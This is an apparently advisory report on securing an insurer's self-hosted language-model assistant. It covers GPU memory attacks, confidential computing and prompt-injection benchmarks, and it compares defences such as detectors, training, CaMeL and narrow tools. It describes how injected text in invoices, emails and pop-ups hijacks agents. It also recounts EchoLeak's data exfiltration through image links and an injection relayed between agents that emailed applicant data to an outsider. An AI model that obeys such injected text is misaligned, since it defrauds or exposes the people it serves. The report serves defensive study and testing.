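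ECC is no longer enough on some cards. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) produced between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four workstation models with ECC turned off. At that rate, several flips sometimes fall within the same 16 bytes. On an A6000 with ECC turned on, the attack caused about one uncorrectable error an hour, and each forced a GPU reset. The researchers also took control of the host, after about four days of preparation, by exploiting two weaknesses. The GPU sometimes "corrected" a triple flip to a wrong value without reporting it, and after a double flip, programs could keep using the damaged data for about 10 milliseconds.

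Lin and colleagues found no bit flips on the GPUs they tested with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the type in most datacenter GPUs for large models. This is reassuring if the insurer's server has HBM, but it doesn't prove that all HBM is safe. The attacker must also run a program on the GPU, which an analyst or a backdoored package can do but a policyholder who sends text to a model cannot.

According to OSG (2026), which supports shared computing for research, NVIDIA's updated guidance recommends combining ECC with an IOMMU, hardware that restricts which parts of the host's memory a GPU can access, and preferring datacenter products where security matters most. Operators should also monitor memory errors and unexpected resets, because a new driver alone does not solve the problem. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) reports that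 the researchers also advise against letting untrusted customers share a physical GPU. The researchers had planned to publish the attack code on 15 November.

### What confidential computing protects

These measures all assume that the machine's operator is trustworthy, whereas confidential computing is meant for cases where the operator may not be. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes a setup in which the processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory with keys that the host's administrators never receive. The system also encrypts traffic between the processor and the GPUs, and between GPUs. Before sending any data, a customer can request attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about the software it has loaded.

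This protects prompts and weights from a curious administrator or an intruder who controls the host. It does not separate two users of the same engine, because the engine handles both users' text inside the protected area. Cache corruption and timing leaks would still be possible.

Physical access is another gap. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built a device for under $1,000 that sits between a server's memory modules and their slots and records the encrypted traffic. Intel and AMD server processors always encrypt the same data at the same address the same way, so repeated patterns remain visible. The researchers used these patterns to recover an Intel attestation key, which let them forge attestations for unprotected machines. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation check by presenting an attestation from a different computer while their own workload ran unprotected.

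AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announced no fix, because AMD does not intend its product to stop physical attacks. Intel (2025) takes the same position. *TEE Anchor* (2026) calls waiting for a robust hardware fix unrealistic. A company that rents confidential servers therefore still has to trust the provider to guard the building. The company can ask for proof that the processor is in a known datacenter, and Chuang and colleagues say some services are introducing this check.

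Measurements of the slowdown vary widely. Asad and Grunseid, who work for a company that sells confidential AI, measured a throughput loss of 1–3% on NVIDIA B200 GPUs with well-configured software, but 30–40% in some standard setups. Most of the avoidable loss came from a fixed delay of about 12 microseconds for every command sent to the GPU. In a synthetic test with about 181 commands per generation step, each step took 2.4 times as long. When they recorded the commands in advance and sent them as one unit, each step took 4% longer.

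Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested an older GPU at Mozilla's subsidiary Anonym. In confidential mode, the first token arrived 21.8% later with one model and 27.8% later with another. They report throughput gaps of 17.7% and 21.1%, calculated as a percentage of the lower, confidential throughput. As a percentage of the original throughput, the losses were 15.0% and 17.5%. The reported gaps are still the right figures for planning, because they show how much capacity a company must add to restore its former throughput.

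Batch size probably explains part of the disagreement. *EnclaveX* (2026) found that the penalty on NVIDIA's H200 was high for small batches and short inputs and fell as both grew, because fixed delays then made up less of the total time. The insurer should measure its own traffic before it buys hardware, and start from the 15–25% spare capacity that Wang and colleagues recommend.

### Choosing what to separate

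The insurer can keep everyone on one engine, give each department its own, or buy separate hardware.

| | Shared engine | Engine per department | Separate hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main advantage | Most cache space and least idle capacity | Faults and timing leaks in one engine do not reach other departments | An attacker who takes over one machine does not automatically control the others |
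| Remaining risk | Any user can affect all the others | Departments still share the host and its administrators | Users of the same machine can still affect each other |
| Main cost | Careful salting and testing | Another copy of the model for each engine | More servers, often partly idle |
| Best suited to | Users with similar rights | Groups with different rights or levels of trust | People who run their own code |

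Memory limits how many separate engines the insurer can run on its server. If each of the eight GPUs has 80 gigabytes, the total is 640. Each engine needs its own copy of the model's weights, which takes up 140 gigabytes at 2 bytes per parameter, so a single engine leaves about 500 gigabytes for the cache. Two engines with four GPUs each would have 180 gigabytes of cache per engine. Four engines with two GPUs each would have only 20 gigabytes per engine, enough for about 61,000 tokens, which is less than a single 100,000-token claim file.

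Two engines are therefore the best choice for this server, one for handlers and one for policyholders. This separates employees from people outside the company, where trust differs most. Each engine should have its own virtual machine and its own processor cores, so that a slowdown like the one GRIEF found in one engine doesn't affect the other. Within each engine, salts separate the users' caches. Analysts who train models or try out downloaded software should work on another machine, because they can run code on the GPU.

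Because the insurer operates the server itself, confidential computing would add little unless the insurer wants to hide claim files from its own administrators. It would be more useful if the insurer moved the model to rented servers.

Keeping the engines separate will be inconvenient on the morning after a storm, when one may be full while the other still has room. Sending the overflow to the other engine would put handlers and policyholders back on the same engine at the busiest time, when caches are under the most pressure. Instead, the insurer should delay summaries and other work that isn't urgent.

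## Measuring how easily a model can be hijacked

Separate engines and salted caches keep users' data apart, but they don't protect the assistant from malicious instructions in an invoice it is supposed to read. NIST calls this kind of indirect prompt injection "agent hijacking". Its success rates against current models differ about fortyfold on the same test. Published figures are easy to misread because testers count different things.

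### Why models obey injected text

A model receives the whole prompt as one text, so it has to infer which sentences are instructions to follow. In *PIPETTE*, a study of training against prompt injection, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) attribute successful attacks to confusion about where an instruction came from. They note that even a model without special training could often ignore a planted instruction if the user pointed it out and told the model to ignore it, but in practice the user doesn't know it is there.

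Successful injections look like part of the agent's task. Some are written as if the user's task were finished and the next one were starting. Others resemble an item on the agent's own to-do list, or a formality the agent must complete before it can answer the user.

A model can refuse when a user asks for something harmful, but refusing is not an adequate defence here because the handler who asks about the invoice needs an answer. The model has to ignore the malicious line and still use the rest of the invoice. An assistant that refused to open any invoice would have an attack success rate of zero but would be useless. He and colleagues therefore measure how often the attack succeeds, how often the agent completes the user's task despite an attack, and how often it completes the task when there is no attack.

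### What a success rate counts

Each test uses scenarios that specify the user's task, the agent's tools and where the hostile text appears. The result also depends on what counts as a successful attack. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between an agent that opens the attacker's page, one that interacts with it, and one that completes the harmful action, such as downloading a malicious file. Counting opened pages will give more successes than counting downloads. For payment fraud at the insurer, the event to count is a proposed payment to the wrong account.

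An attacker may also want to go unnoticed. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analyse a public competition to hijack AI agents without the user noticing. Gray Swan, a startup that tests AI models, ran it with British and American government institutes and several AI companies. The 464 participants made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and no model was immune. The requirement to go unnoticed is relevant to the insurer because a person releases each payment, and she has less reason to stop one if the assistant's answer looks normal.

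Testers also choose whether to count successes per attempt or per scenario within a set number of attempts. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, lists a contest in which 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts succeeded, but 26% of participants (1,179 of 4,508) succeeded at least once.

Finally, the attack may be fixed or adaptive. A fixed attack replays prewritten texts. He and colleagues point out that machine-learning researchers call an attacker "adaptive" if they know the defence, while security researchers use the word for one who revises the attack after each result. A demanding test allows the attacker both to know the defence and to revise the attack.

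Model makers don't agree on how to measure hijacking. VentureBeat compared the safety documents available in mid-2026. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 covered tool use, coding, computer use and browsing, and for most of these it showed how the attack success rate rose with repeated attempts. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score for known attacks through connections to other services. Google published no prompt injection results for Gemini 3. A buyer can't rank models from these documents and needs results from one tester who ran the same test on every model.

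### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

A fraudster who fails with one invoice can send another. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Gray Swan's 2025 results for Claude Opus 4.5, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, differ from this formula.

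| Attempts | Measured | Independent attempts | Vulnerable and resistant scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | 63% |

The measured rate falls far below the formula at 100 attempts because the attempts are not independent. When one attack fails in a scenario, others tend to fail there too. A simple explanation, shown in the last column, is that 63% of the scenarios are vulnerable, with a 7.5% chance of success at each attempt, and the other 37% resist every attempt. This fits all three measurements, but it doesn't prove that any scenario is immune. A thousand attempts or a better attacker might succeed in some of the resistant ones.

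The insurer therefore has to test repeated attempts, because a single-attempt rate doesn't measure the risk from a persistent fraudster. It should also record which scenarios fail, since an average would hide a payment scenario that fails almost every time. Opus 4.5 had a single-attempt rate of 4.7%, but a fraudster with ten invoices would have about a one-in-three chance of succeeding at least once. Opus 4.5 was the best model in that comparison, and some rivals had rates as high as 92%.

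### Current rates and the risk of hosting open weights

Gray Swan launched its tracker on 1 December 2026. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, gives the chance that an injection succeeds within 15 different attacks.

| Model | Weights | Hijacked within 15 attacks | Implied minimum per attack |
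|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | Closed | 2.3% | 0.16% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Closed | 2.5% | 0.17% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | 64.7% | 6.7% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Open | 94.3% | 17% |

The last column shows the success rate of a single attack, calculated from the rate after 15 attempts by reversing the formula for independent attempts. These values are minimums because, if successes cluster in certain scenarios, the average single attack must succeed more often to produce the same result after 15 attempts.

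Anthropic's models came close behind the two Gemini models, and iAfrica reports that open-weight models were generally more vulnerable than closed ones. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data. It says it pays for the public tests itself and controls the results. It also developed 12 new tests with Nvidia, whose model did worst on this test, so there is no sign that Gray Swan favoured a partner.

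The best closed models were already hard to hijack in the summer. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports that, on a Gray Swan benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts, compared with 20.0% within 15 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The benchmark's 1,130 attacks covered 28 scenarios in coding, tool use and graphical interfaces, and none of those areas closely resembles insurance claims. The December tracker uses version 2.0 of the injection benchmark, so small differences between the August and December figures mean little.

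Anthropic also tested Opus 5 as a browser agent. Attacks succeeded 3.7% of the time against the model alone, and in none of 129 scenarios when Anthropic turned on additional safeguards. These safeguards check what the model reads for injections and review risky actions before the agent carries them out. A company that downloads an open-weight model has to build or buy such safeguards itself.

Some makers of open-weight models say openly that safety is the customer's job, including one who puts customers "in the driver seat", as quoted in Help Net Security's *How attackers use patience to push past AI guardrails* (2025). The article also describes Cisco's tests of eight open-weight models. Single messages got around the models' restrictions in just over a tenth of cases on average, while longer conversations did so in over 60%. These attacks came through the chat rather than through text hidden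 in documents, so the result matters most for the insurer's policyholder website.

Open weights also let an attacker practise in private. A fraudster who learns which model the insurer uses can download it and try thousands of invoices without leaving a trace in the insurer's logs. Keeping the model's name secret helps only partly, because Zou reports in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that 15–50% of attacks also work on other models.

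Self-hosting does let the insurer train the model further, and the model doesn't change until the insurer replaces it, so test results stay valid for longer. But an insurer using a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro should assume that a fraudster with fifteen different invoices will probably hijack the assistant, and should design the application so that a hijacked assistant can do little.

### Wording and marking

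The simplest defences change only the prompt. Developers can tell the model to ignore instructions in documents, or repeat the handler's question after the document, at the end of the prompt. They can also mark off outside text with special symbols.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences, including these, against stronger attackers. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Its programs proposed attacks, scored the results and varied the best ones. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the 12 defences, but the team achieved rates above 90% against most of them.

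Marking and repetition both did well against the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a public set of simulated office tasks, with attack success rates as low as 1%. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Participants in a competition also found 265 successful attacks on marking and 178 on repetition. Many successful attacks presented the attacker's task as a necessary step in the user's task. Repeating the user's question can't prevent this, because the model still treats the attacker's task as part of answering it.

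Even against fixed attacks, the benefit depends on the model. He et al. tested Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, with five fixed attacks on AgentDojo. Marking reduced the attacks' average success rate from 33.3% to 29.1%, and repetition reduced it to 17.1%. Marking made almost no difference against an attack that imitated the format of chat messages. The insurer should still use both methods because they require few resources and stop some crude attacks, but it shouldn't lower its risk estimate because of them.

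### Training against known attacks

A model maker can also use examples of injections to train the model to ignore them. Nasr and colleagues tested one such defence, Meta-SecAlign. The reported success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attacks against it was 2%, but their adaptive attack succeeded 96% of the time.

He and colleagues tested the same defence on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and their stronger adaptive attack had a success rate of only 12.5%. The difference is probably due more to the attackers than to the defence. He and colleagues used a small model to write the attacks and allowed about 250 attempts per task. That attacker hijacked the undefended Llama model in only 17.5% of tasks, so there were few successful attacks for Meta-SecAlign to prevent.

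Developers often use automated tools to find successful attacks on a model and then train the model on them. The tool that finds more attacks does not always produce the safer model. He et al. compared two such tools on 560 practice tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded in 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded in 33.39% and collected 4,282. The researchers trained a copy of the model on each collection, then tested both copies with three unfamiliar attacks. In the worst case, attackers hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's collection in 47.5% of tasks, compared with 27.5% for the copy trained on RL-Hammer's.

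The larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of four such comparisons, across two models and two training methods, but the test had only 40 tasks. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* reports that 19 tasks were hijacked against 11 in one comparison. It also says the researchers chose tasks in which simple attacks had already hijacked the unprotected Qwen model. The other three comparisons differed by only one or two tasks, which could easily be chance. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that more attacks improve a defence, but only weak evidence that they weaken it.

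He and colleagues suspect that the tools keep rediscovering the same few tricks in new words. To reward variety, their own tool, PIPETTE, has a language model describe how each successful attack redirects the agent, and sorts the descriptions into a list of techniques. When a new attack arrives, another model grades how fully the known techniques explain it. The tool then receives an extra reward of

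S × (1 − E)

where S is 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 otherwise, and E runs from 0 for an entirely new technique to 1 for a familiar one. A reworded old trick earns almost nothing.

With the same training methods, PIPETTE's collections gave the lowest worst-case rates in all four comparisons, from 2.5% to 20%. They were the largest collections, so size by itself does not worsen the results. The full system also trains the agent to check before each action that it serves a goal the user set. A document may supply data for that goal but may not add a new goal.

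The fully trained agents resisted fixed attacks more than 99% of the time on average. Under the stronger adaptive attack, the new training cut the attack's success rate from 92.5% to 10% on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model already trained against injections, and from 70% to 5% on a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. The small Qwen model completed slightly more ordinary tasks after the training, 65% compared with 62%. This is the most promising result for a company that hosts open weights, but nobody has yet repeated it with attackers as strong as those of Nasr and colleagues. The insurer can't install the method today because the researchers plan to release their code only when the paper is formally published.

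### Detectors and the work they block

A detector is a guardrail that reads incoming text and flags suspected injections. Nasr and colleagues' attacks succeeded in more than 90% of cases against three detectors and in 71% against a fourth, PIGuard. Many of the successful injections looked like ordinary business notes, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also flag many harmless documents.

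Another defence, MELON, runs the model a second time with the user's question replaced by a request to summarise the documents. If the same tool call appears again, it probably came from a document rather than the user. Attackers succeeded 76% of the time when they didn't know about this check, and 95% of the time when they knew and used texts that affected the model differently when it was only summarising.

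These attackers had advantages that a fraudster may lack. They could spend heavily on computing, since Nasr and colleagues wanted to find out whether anyone could break the defences, not how much it would cost. When attacking the detectors, they also saw the detector's confidence score after each attempt, whereas a fraudster who uploads invoices to the insurer sees only whether money arrives. But he could practise on a copy of the model and the detector, since several of these detectors are also available for download.

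The finding has held up since 2025. In a November 2026 study of web agents by Zhang, Zhong and their co-authors, attackers had at most ten rounds of revision, and their attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on average across 21 combinations of defence and agent type. The attackers' pop-ups looked harmless in a screenshot, but their buttons linked to the attacker, so a defence that received only the screenshot lacked the evidence it needed. The insurer could make a similar mistake if its detector checked only the text extracted from an invoice while the model also received the image.

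Detectors can also prevent users from finishing their work. He et al. measured this on Qwen3-4B, using the attack that imitates chat messages.

| Defence | Attack succeeded | User's task completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2% | 31.9% |
| PromptGuard | 0.2% | 16.2% |
| PIGuard | 1.4% | 31.0% |
| MELON | 6.0% | 23.8% |
| PIPETTE training | 1.4% | 58.1% |

PromptGuard stopped nearly every attack, but the agent completed half as many tasks as it did without a defence. Detectors of this type discard the whole flagged document, including the facts the user asked about. When there was no attack, PromptGuard and PIGuard did not reduce the Qwen model's task completion rate, but they reduced the smaller Llama model's rate by several percentage points.

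The insurer can avoid most of this loss by sending flagged invoices to a handler, who reads them without the assistant. The claim then takes longer but doesn't stall. A detector used this way is worth having against unsophisticated fraudsters, and its alerts would reveal some attempts the insurer would otherwise never learn about.

### The filter with a perfect score

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) reports a defence that never failed. The researchers put three secrets, including an authentication token, into a system prompt and let an automated attacker try to extract them. The attacker sent ten messages per round, kept the five best and revised them, for up to 500 rounds. The researchers compared nine configurations, from no defence to all defences combined.

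Rules in the prompt failed after 49 rounds, marking after 84, and security rules at both ends of the prompt after 277. An output filter, which blocks any reply containing text from the system prompt, allowed no leaks in three runs of 5,000 attacks. The combination that included the filter also allowed none in three runs of the same size. The paper reports a total of zero leaks in 15,000 attacks, although three runs of each configuration would make 30,000.

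Deep and colleagues found zero leaks with the filter partly because of how they counted them. They counted a reply as a leak when it contained one of the secrets, the assistant's name, or at least seven consecutive words from the system prompt. The filter also searched for matching text, so it removed the replies that would have counted as leaks. A reply that reworded or encoded a secret could have passed the filter without being counted. They acknowledge this limitation in their discussion, but their abstract reports the zero without mentioning it.

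Their own comparison also weakens the claim that only the filter works. When they removed it from the combined defence, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but the highest score was 0.10. A single leaked secret would have scored 0.30, so no secret got past the remaining defences in a form that the scoring could detect.

Most of the paper's authors work for Swept AI, which sells security testing for AI. The paper recommends restricting sensitive AI systems to trusted staff until tools "like Swept AI" have verified their defences. This commercial interest is a reason to read the conclusions with care, though it doesn't make the measurements wrong.

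The study also provides little evidence about the invoice attack, because its attacker typed into the chat to obtain secrets, while the insurer's fraudster hides text in a document to obtain a payment. A filter that searches replies for passwords would not detect a proposed payment to a new account. Still, the advice to keep secrets out of prompts and enforce important rules in ordinary code is sound. Code can compare an account number with a list of verified accounts far more reliably than it can recognise every disguised password.

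The most useful finding for testers is that a short test can make a vulnerable configuration look safe. The configuration with security rules at both ends of the prompt leaked only a fragment of its instructions in the first 25 rounds, but had leaked nearly all of them by round 277.

### A test plan for the insurer

The insurer should test the complete application, including the prompt, the detector and the model's exact settings. A single setting can make a large difference. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that turning on reasoning mode reduced the attack success rate against Grok 4.1 Fast from 88.3% to 43.5%.

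The acceptance limit can be based on the rate assumed in the threat register, which is one successful payment hijack a year before account verification. If the insurer expects 20 fraudsters a year to try this, each with up to 15 invoices, then at most 5% of the fraudsters can succeed without exceeding that rate. The figure of 20 is a guess, and if the insurer expected 100 fraudsters, the limit would be 1%.

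| Part of the test | The insurer's choice |
|---|---|
| Scenarios | 59 different claims with hostile text in an invoice, letter or photograph |
| Attacker's goal | A proposed payment to an account that does not belong to the claim |
| Attempts | 15 per scenario, each revised after the previous result |
| Attackers | An automated tool for every scenario, plus people who know the defences |
| Long runs | 250 attempts in each of ten further scenarios, to find slow failures |
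| Ordinary work | 300 old claims questions, with and without hostile text in the file |
| Acceptance limit | No success in the 59 scenarios, and at most 2 percentage points fewer correct answers on clean files |

Human testers are necessary because automated tools miss attacks. In a subset of the tests by Nasr and colleagues, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them. The testers should see the assistant's full output, as a fraudster practising on his own copy would. A program judges success by reading the account number in the tool call. It must not reuse the detector's verdict, which would repeat Swept AI's mistake.

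The number 59 comes from the chance of seeing no successes by luck. If attackers succeed in a share p of scenarios, the chance that n randomly chosen scenarios all resist is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Scenarios without a success | Highest compatible rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
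| 40 | 7.2% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 129 | 2.3% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

If the true success rate were above 5%, the insurer would have less than a one-in-twenty chance of seeing no successful attacks in 59 scenarios. Seeing none doesn't prove that the rate is zero. Likewise, Anthropic's result of no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios is compatible with a rate of up to 2.3%.

The insurer must count scenarios here, not attempts, because attempts within one scenario tend to succeed or fail together, as they did with Opus 4.5. Its 885 attempts (59 × 15) will therefore provide much less information than 885 independent trials, so it can't use 3/885 to conclude that the rate is below 0.4% per attempt. The result also applies only to claims like those in the test and attackers no better than the testers. A new technique could suddenly raise the rate, so the insurer should repeat the test with new attacks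 every few months, and after every change to the model, prompt, tools or detector.

If the insurer requires a perfect result, a model with a true rate of 2.3%, like the best one in Gray Swan's tracker, would pass only about one time in four. With 300 scenarios, the insurer could accept up to eight successful attacks and still support the 5% limit, and the same model would pass about three times in four. The insurer should choose the number of scenarios before starting, because adding more until the result looks acceptable would invalidate the calculation.

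NIST also recommends looking at the results for each task, not just the average. For example, if all eight successful attacks involved photographs of handwritten invoices, the insurer could send such photographs to a handler and keep using the assistant for the rest.

At Kimi K3.1 Pro's rate, attackers would succeed in about 38 of the 59 scenarios. The insurer could train the model further or choose another, but until it did, it would have to withhold the payment tool whenever the assistant had read text from outside.

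## Limiting what a hijacked or mistaken model can do

A persistent fraudster would probably succeed in hijacking the assistant, so the application around it has to limit the damage. According to Cyber Security News, Steve Wilson and Rock Lambros, who lead OWASP's 2026 list, advise engineers to work on limiting the damage instead of trying to build a model that "cannot be fooled". For the insurer, this means working out the most a completely hijacked assistant could pay out, and then reducing that amount.

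### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

An attacker can steal data from a system that has access to private data, reads the attacker's text, and can send data out. Simon Willison, the software developer who named prompt injection, calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (2025).

A hijacked assistant can also do harm without stealing anything, for example by changing a record or paying a stranger. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) therefore widens the third element. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, it allows an agent no more than two of these properties in one session:

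- A: it processes untrustworthy input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three properties must not work autonomously. Its actions need approval from a person or another reliable check. An agent may also switch properties during a session if it can't switch back. For example, it can browse the internet, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

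The insurer's assistant has all three properties: it reads invoices (A), opens claim files (B) and proposes payments (C). It needs A to read the plumber's invoice and B to know what the policy covers. Giving up C is the least disruptive choice, but the handler then has to enter every payment herself.

Meta warns that the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes or against false statements in its answers. The rule also depends on developers noticing every way data can leave the system. Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions from their emails and files. In the attack known as EchoLeak, data could leave Copilot even though it could not send email.

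### EchoLeak, link by link

In January 2025 the security company Aim Labs reported to Microsoft that a single email from outside could make Copilot leak internal data. The recipient only had to ask Copilot an ordinary question later, without clicking on anything. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack (CVE-2025-32711) from public reports.

| Link | What happened | What would have cut it |
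|---|---|---|
| Entry | The email's instructions read like a request to its human recipient, and Microsoft's injection detector missed them | A better detector, but not reliably |
| Retrieval | Copilot put the email into the same prompt as internal files | Using outside emails only when the employee asks about them |
| Reply | The model wrote confidential details into a web address, in a format that the link filter did not recognise | Removing every address that is not on an approved list |
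| Display | The employee's program loaded that address automatically, as an image | Never loading remote images in answers |
| Exit | The browser blocked unknown sites but allowed a Microsoft service that fetched the attacker's address | Allowing no service that forwards requests |

Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and found no evidence that criminals had used it. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in a vulnerability database, also lists exploitation as "none". EchoLeak therefore shows that such an attack chain can work in a widely used product, but it isn't evidence of actual losses.

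Reddy and Gujral also rate which controls stop which link. They ran no experiments, although their explanation of the ratings mentions "our tests". They write that EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses unknown senders' emails to answer internal questions, yet they rate this control as failing to prevent the leak. Their argument is more convincing than the rating, because an email that never enters the prompt can't influence the reply.

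Blocking any one step would have stopped the attack, and ordinary code can block every step except the first. The insurer can show the assistant's answers as plain text, with links only to its own documents and no remote images, and handlers would lose very little.

### The user's permissions and narrow tools

OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* describes an assistant that summarises a user's mailbox through a plugin that can also send messages. A hostile email could make the assistant forward the user's mail. The developer can prevent this by choosing a plugin that only reads mail, giving the assistant read-only access to the mailbox, or requiring the user to press "send".

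The application applies the handler's own permissions by passing her identity to the claims database with each request. The database, not the model, checks whether she may see the file. The assistant can still misuse any right she has. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions its holder has authorised. The insurer should therefore further limit the assistant's access to the claim the handler has open, and end that access when she closes the claim.

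A narrow tool does only one job. OWASP advises against a tool that can run any system command when the application only needs to write a file. At the insurer, a tool that lists earlier payments on the open claim can replace one that can run any database query. Developers should also remove tools left over from a trial.

*Prompt Injection Evals* (Mikhalev, 2026) shows that restricting a tool can limit what an unreliable model does. Mikhalev gave six small open-weight models reports containing hidden instructions, along with an email tool that accepted only addresses inside an invented company. The worst models followed the hidden instructions in 6 of 12 attempts, but the tool server refused every attempt to email an outside address. In a further run, he hid the address rule from one of these models, which then tried 37 times to email outside addresses and failed each time.

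These zeros depend on the code that checks the address, not on the models' resistance to injection, so a cleverer injection would change them only if it exploited a fault in the check. But the tool allowed every address inside the company, and one model sent 17 emails to colleagues nobody had named. A tool that accepted only the recipients the user had chosen would have blocked those emails too.

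### Making the plan before reading the invoice

Even a narrow tool can be dangerous if the text of an invoice can determine when the assistant uses it. For many tasks, the application can set the order of steps before the model reads any outside text. For example, paying a bill always means reading the file and then sending the money, so nothing in the file needs to add a step.

Willison proposed in 2023 dividing the work between two models, one that plans and one that reads. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues developed this idea into a system, CaMeL, in 2025. Suppose the handler asks CaMeL to prepare payment of the plumber's invoice.

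1. The planning model receives her request and a description of the tools, but no documents. It writes a short program that fetches the invoice, extracts the amount, looks up the policyholder's verified account and proposes the payment.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the invoice where the planning model can't see it.
3. The reading model receives the invoice and returns the amount. It has no tools.
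4. The interpreter tags the amount with its origin. Anything the program computes from the amount gets the same tag.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the tags with the insurer's rules. One rule could forbid payment into any account number that came from an uploaded document.

Hidden text can still make the reading model return the wrong amount. It can't add a second payment, because the program doesn't contain one, and it can't change the account.

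Separating the models is not enough without the tags. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, a 2026 paper with computer-checked definitions and proofs, gives an example in which the reading model copies private notes into a reply and the program sends it to an outsider. With tags, the interpreter blocks the reply whatever the reading model does. However, the attacker must not see the details of blocked requests, since those can also contain the notes.

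Tags on data can also miss information that a program reveals through its choices. If the program sends "1" when an invoice mentions a second home and "0" when it doesn't, the recipient learns a private fact without receiving any private text. CaMeL has a strict mode intended to prevent this, but *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby et al., 2026) found that CaMeL's tracking still overlooks some cases, such as a value that stays the same because the program skipped a step. These gaps matter more for secrets than for the insurer's payments, because they don't let an invoice add a step to the program.

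### What CaMeL costs in completed work

CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's simulated office tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports these figures from CaMeL's original paper.

CaMeL reduced task completion more in later tests. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) used 112 industrial maintenance tasks in which one agent delegates work to others. When every agent ran CaMeL, the share of completed tasks fell by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. Most failures occurred because the program had to specify every step before reading any data. Developers also had to describe each tool's output format in advance, because the planning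 model never receives actual results.

AgentDojo is unusually easy for agents with fixed plans, because only 6 of its 97 tasks require a change of plan. All 60 tasks in *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) require one. The paper also tests two defences that are more flexible than a fixed plan. Progent checks each tool call against rules that it updates during the task, while DRIFT makes a plan first but can approve departures from it. The results below are for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

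| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.7% | 20.6% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 25.0% | 1.6% |
| DRIFT | 36.7% | 1.1% |

CaMeL's perfect security score means little because it completed none of the tasks, a failure Li and colleagues attribute to its fixed plan. A lack of tool-specific rules may also have contributed. *AutoDojo* (2026), another benchmark paper, excluded CaMeL from its own tests on these tasks because CaMeL needs extensive rules for each set of tools. Newer models might write better plans, but no model can plan for a step it cannot foresee.

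CaMeL's protection has a gap when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a group of three agents to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. A hidden instruction in the applicant database passed through the first two agents as harmless data. The second agent included it in a request to the third, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicant data to an outsider. The researchers' successor to CaMeL, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels, so the receiving agent's planning model never sees the data.

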